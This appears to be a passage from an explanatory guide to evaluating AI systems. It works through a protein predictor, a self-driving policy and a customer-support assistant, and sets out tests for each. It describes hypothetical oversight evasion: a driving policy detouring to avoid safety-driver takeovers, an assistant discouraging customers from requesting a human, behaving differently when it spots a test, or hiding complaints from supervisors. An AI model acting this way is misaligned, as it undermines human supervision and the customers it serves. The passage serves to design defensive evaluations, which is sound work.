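An evaluator can learn most of what matters about the protein-structure predictor from its design. Training scored each prediction separately, and no prediction affects the next input, so there is no sequence of actions to plan. The predictor's outputs also can't improve its score by influencing an operator. Ward and colleagues proved that a system can't intend an outcome unless its outputs can affect its score through that outcome, so the evaluator can skip tests for resisting shutdown, deceiving testers or recognising tests.

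She should still check how the company chooses between versions. If the company keeps whichever version brings customers back, it could select for predictions that please them, just as population-based training selected for effects that no single learner was pursuing. To assess misuse, she also needs to know which dangerous proteins the predictor would help someone design, how much it adds to existing tools, and who can get access to its weights.

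The assessment should start again if someone connects the predictor to an automated laboratory that makes the proteins, measures them and trains the network on the results. The predictor's outputs would then affect its later inputs and rewards, so it would have something to plan. Assessors should also reconsider the risk of misuse if the predictor is given a new task, such as proposing sequences instead of predicting shapes, even if nothing else changes.

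The driving policy's environment includes its operators, so the evaluator has to find out what the policy learned about them. The penalty for takeovers favours detours around roads where safety drivers often take the wheel. Such a detour is good if the road is dangerous, but bad if the policy has learned to avoid supervision.

Danger and driver takeovers usually occur together, as the coin and the wall did in CoinRun, so the evaluator should separate them. If the car can sense the driver's hands near the wheel, a simulator can pair nervous drivers with safe roads and relaxed drivers with dangerous ones.

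| Simulated trip | A policy that avoids danger | A policy that avoids takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Safe road, hands near the wheel | Drives on | Detours |
| Dangerous road, hands in the driver's lap | Detours | Drives on |

A real policy may do some of each, so the evaluator needs many trips. If the policy avoids supervision on 1% of suitable trips, a test of 100 such trips will miss the behavior 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). About 300 trips with no unexplained detours would give 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%, at least for roads like those in the test.

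To look for planning, the evaluator could train probes to read the car's future path from the network's activity, then change that activity and see whether the car takes a different route, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban agent. A good driver needs to plan, so finding a plan would not be alarming in itself. She could use how far ahead the network plans to decide how long her takeover tests should be.

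An evaluator of a self-driving car can skip testing whether its network knows about weapons, can persuade people in conversation or can copy itself to other computers, provided that the network learned only from driving and outputs only steering and braking. The evaluator should reopen the assessment if the company changes the reward, adds a camera facing the driver, or lets the network choose which recordings engineers see. If the company replaces the network with one built on a general model, hardly any of the earlier results will still apply, even though the car does the same job.

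The support assistant is a general-purpose system with a narrow job, so the evaluator can skip much less. She can probably rely on the original developer's tests of the model's knowledge, because fine-tuning on a few thousand chats about parcels won't add knowledge of virology. But fine-tuning changed models' behavior in the emergent misalignment experiments, so she can't rely on the developer's behavioral tests. She should ask the same questions before and after the fine-tuning, including many unrelated to parcels.

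The company may also have given the assistant a reason to avoid supervision. If it rewards the assistant for every chat that ends without a human colleague stepping in, the assistant could learn to discourage customers from asking for one. The evaluator can test for this by comparing versions trained with and without that reward. If a version plans within a conversation, she can also tell it that a colleague will take over the chat no matter what it says. If it then stops discouraging the customer from asking, it had probably been doing so partly to avoid the handover.

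Finally, she should give it the same requests with and without clues that it is being tested, and let it use its real tools in a sealed copy of the company's systems. An assistant that can issue refunds and edit customer records might be able to get rid of a complaint before a supervisor reads it.

The system should be reassessed whenever it gets new tools, memory that lasts between chats, further fine-tuning or a new version of the underlying model. The supplier may install a new version without the shop changing anything.
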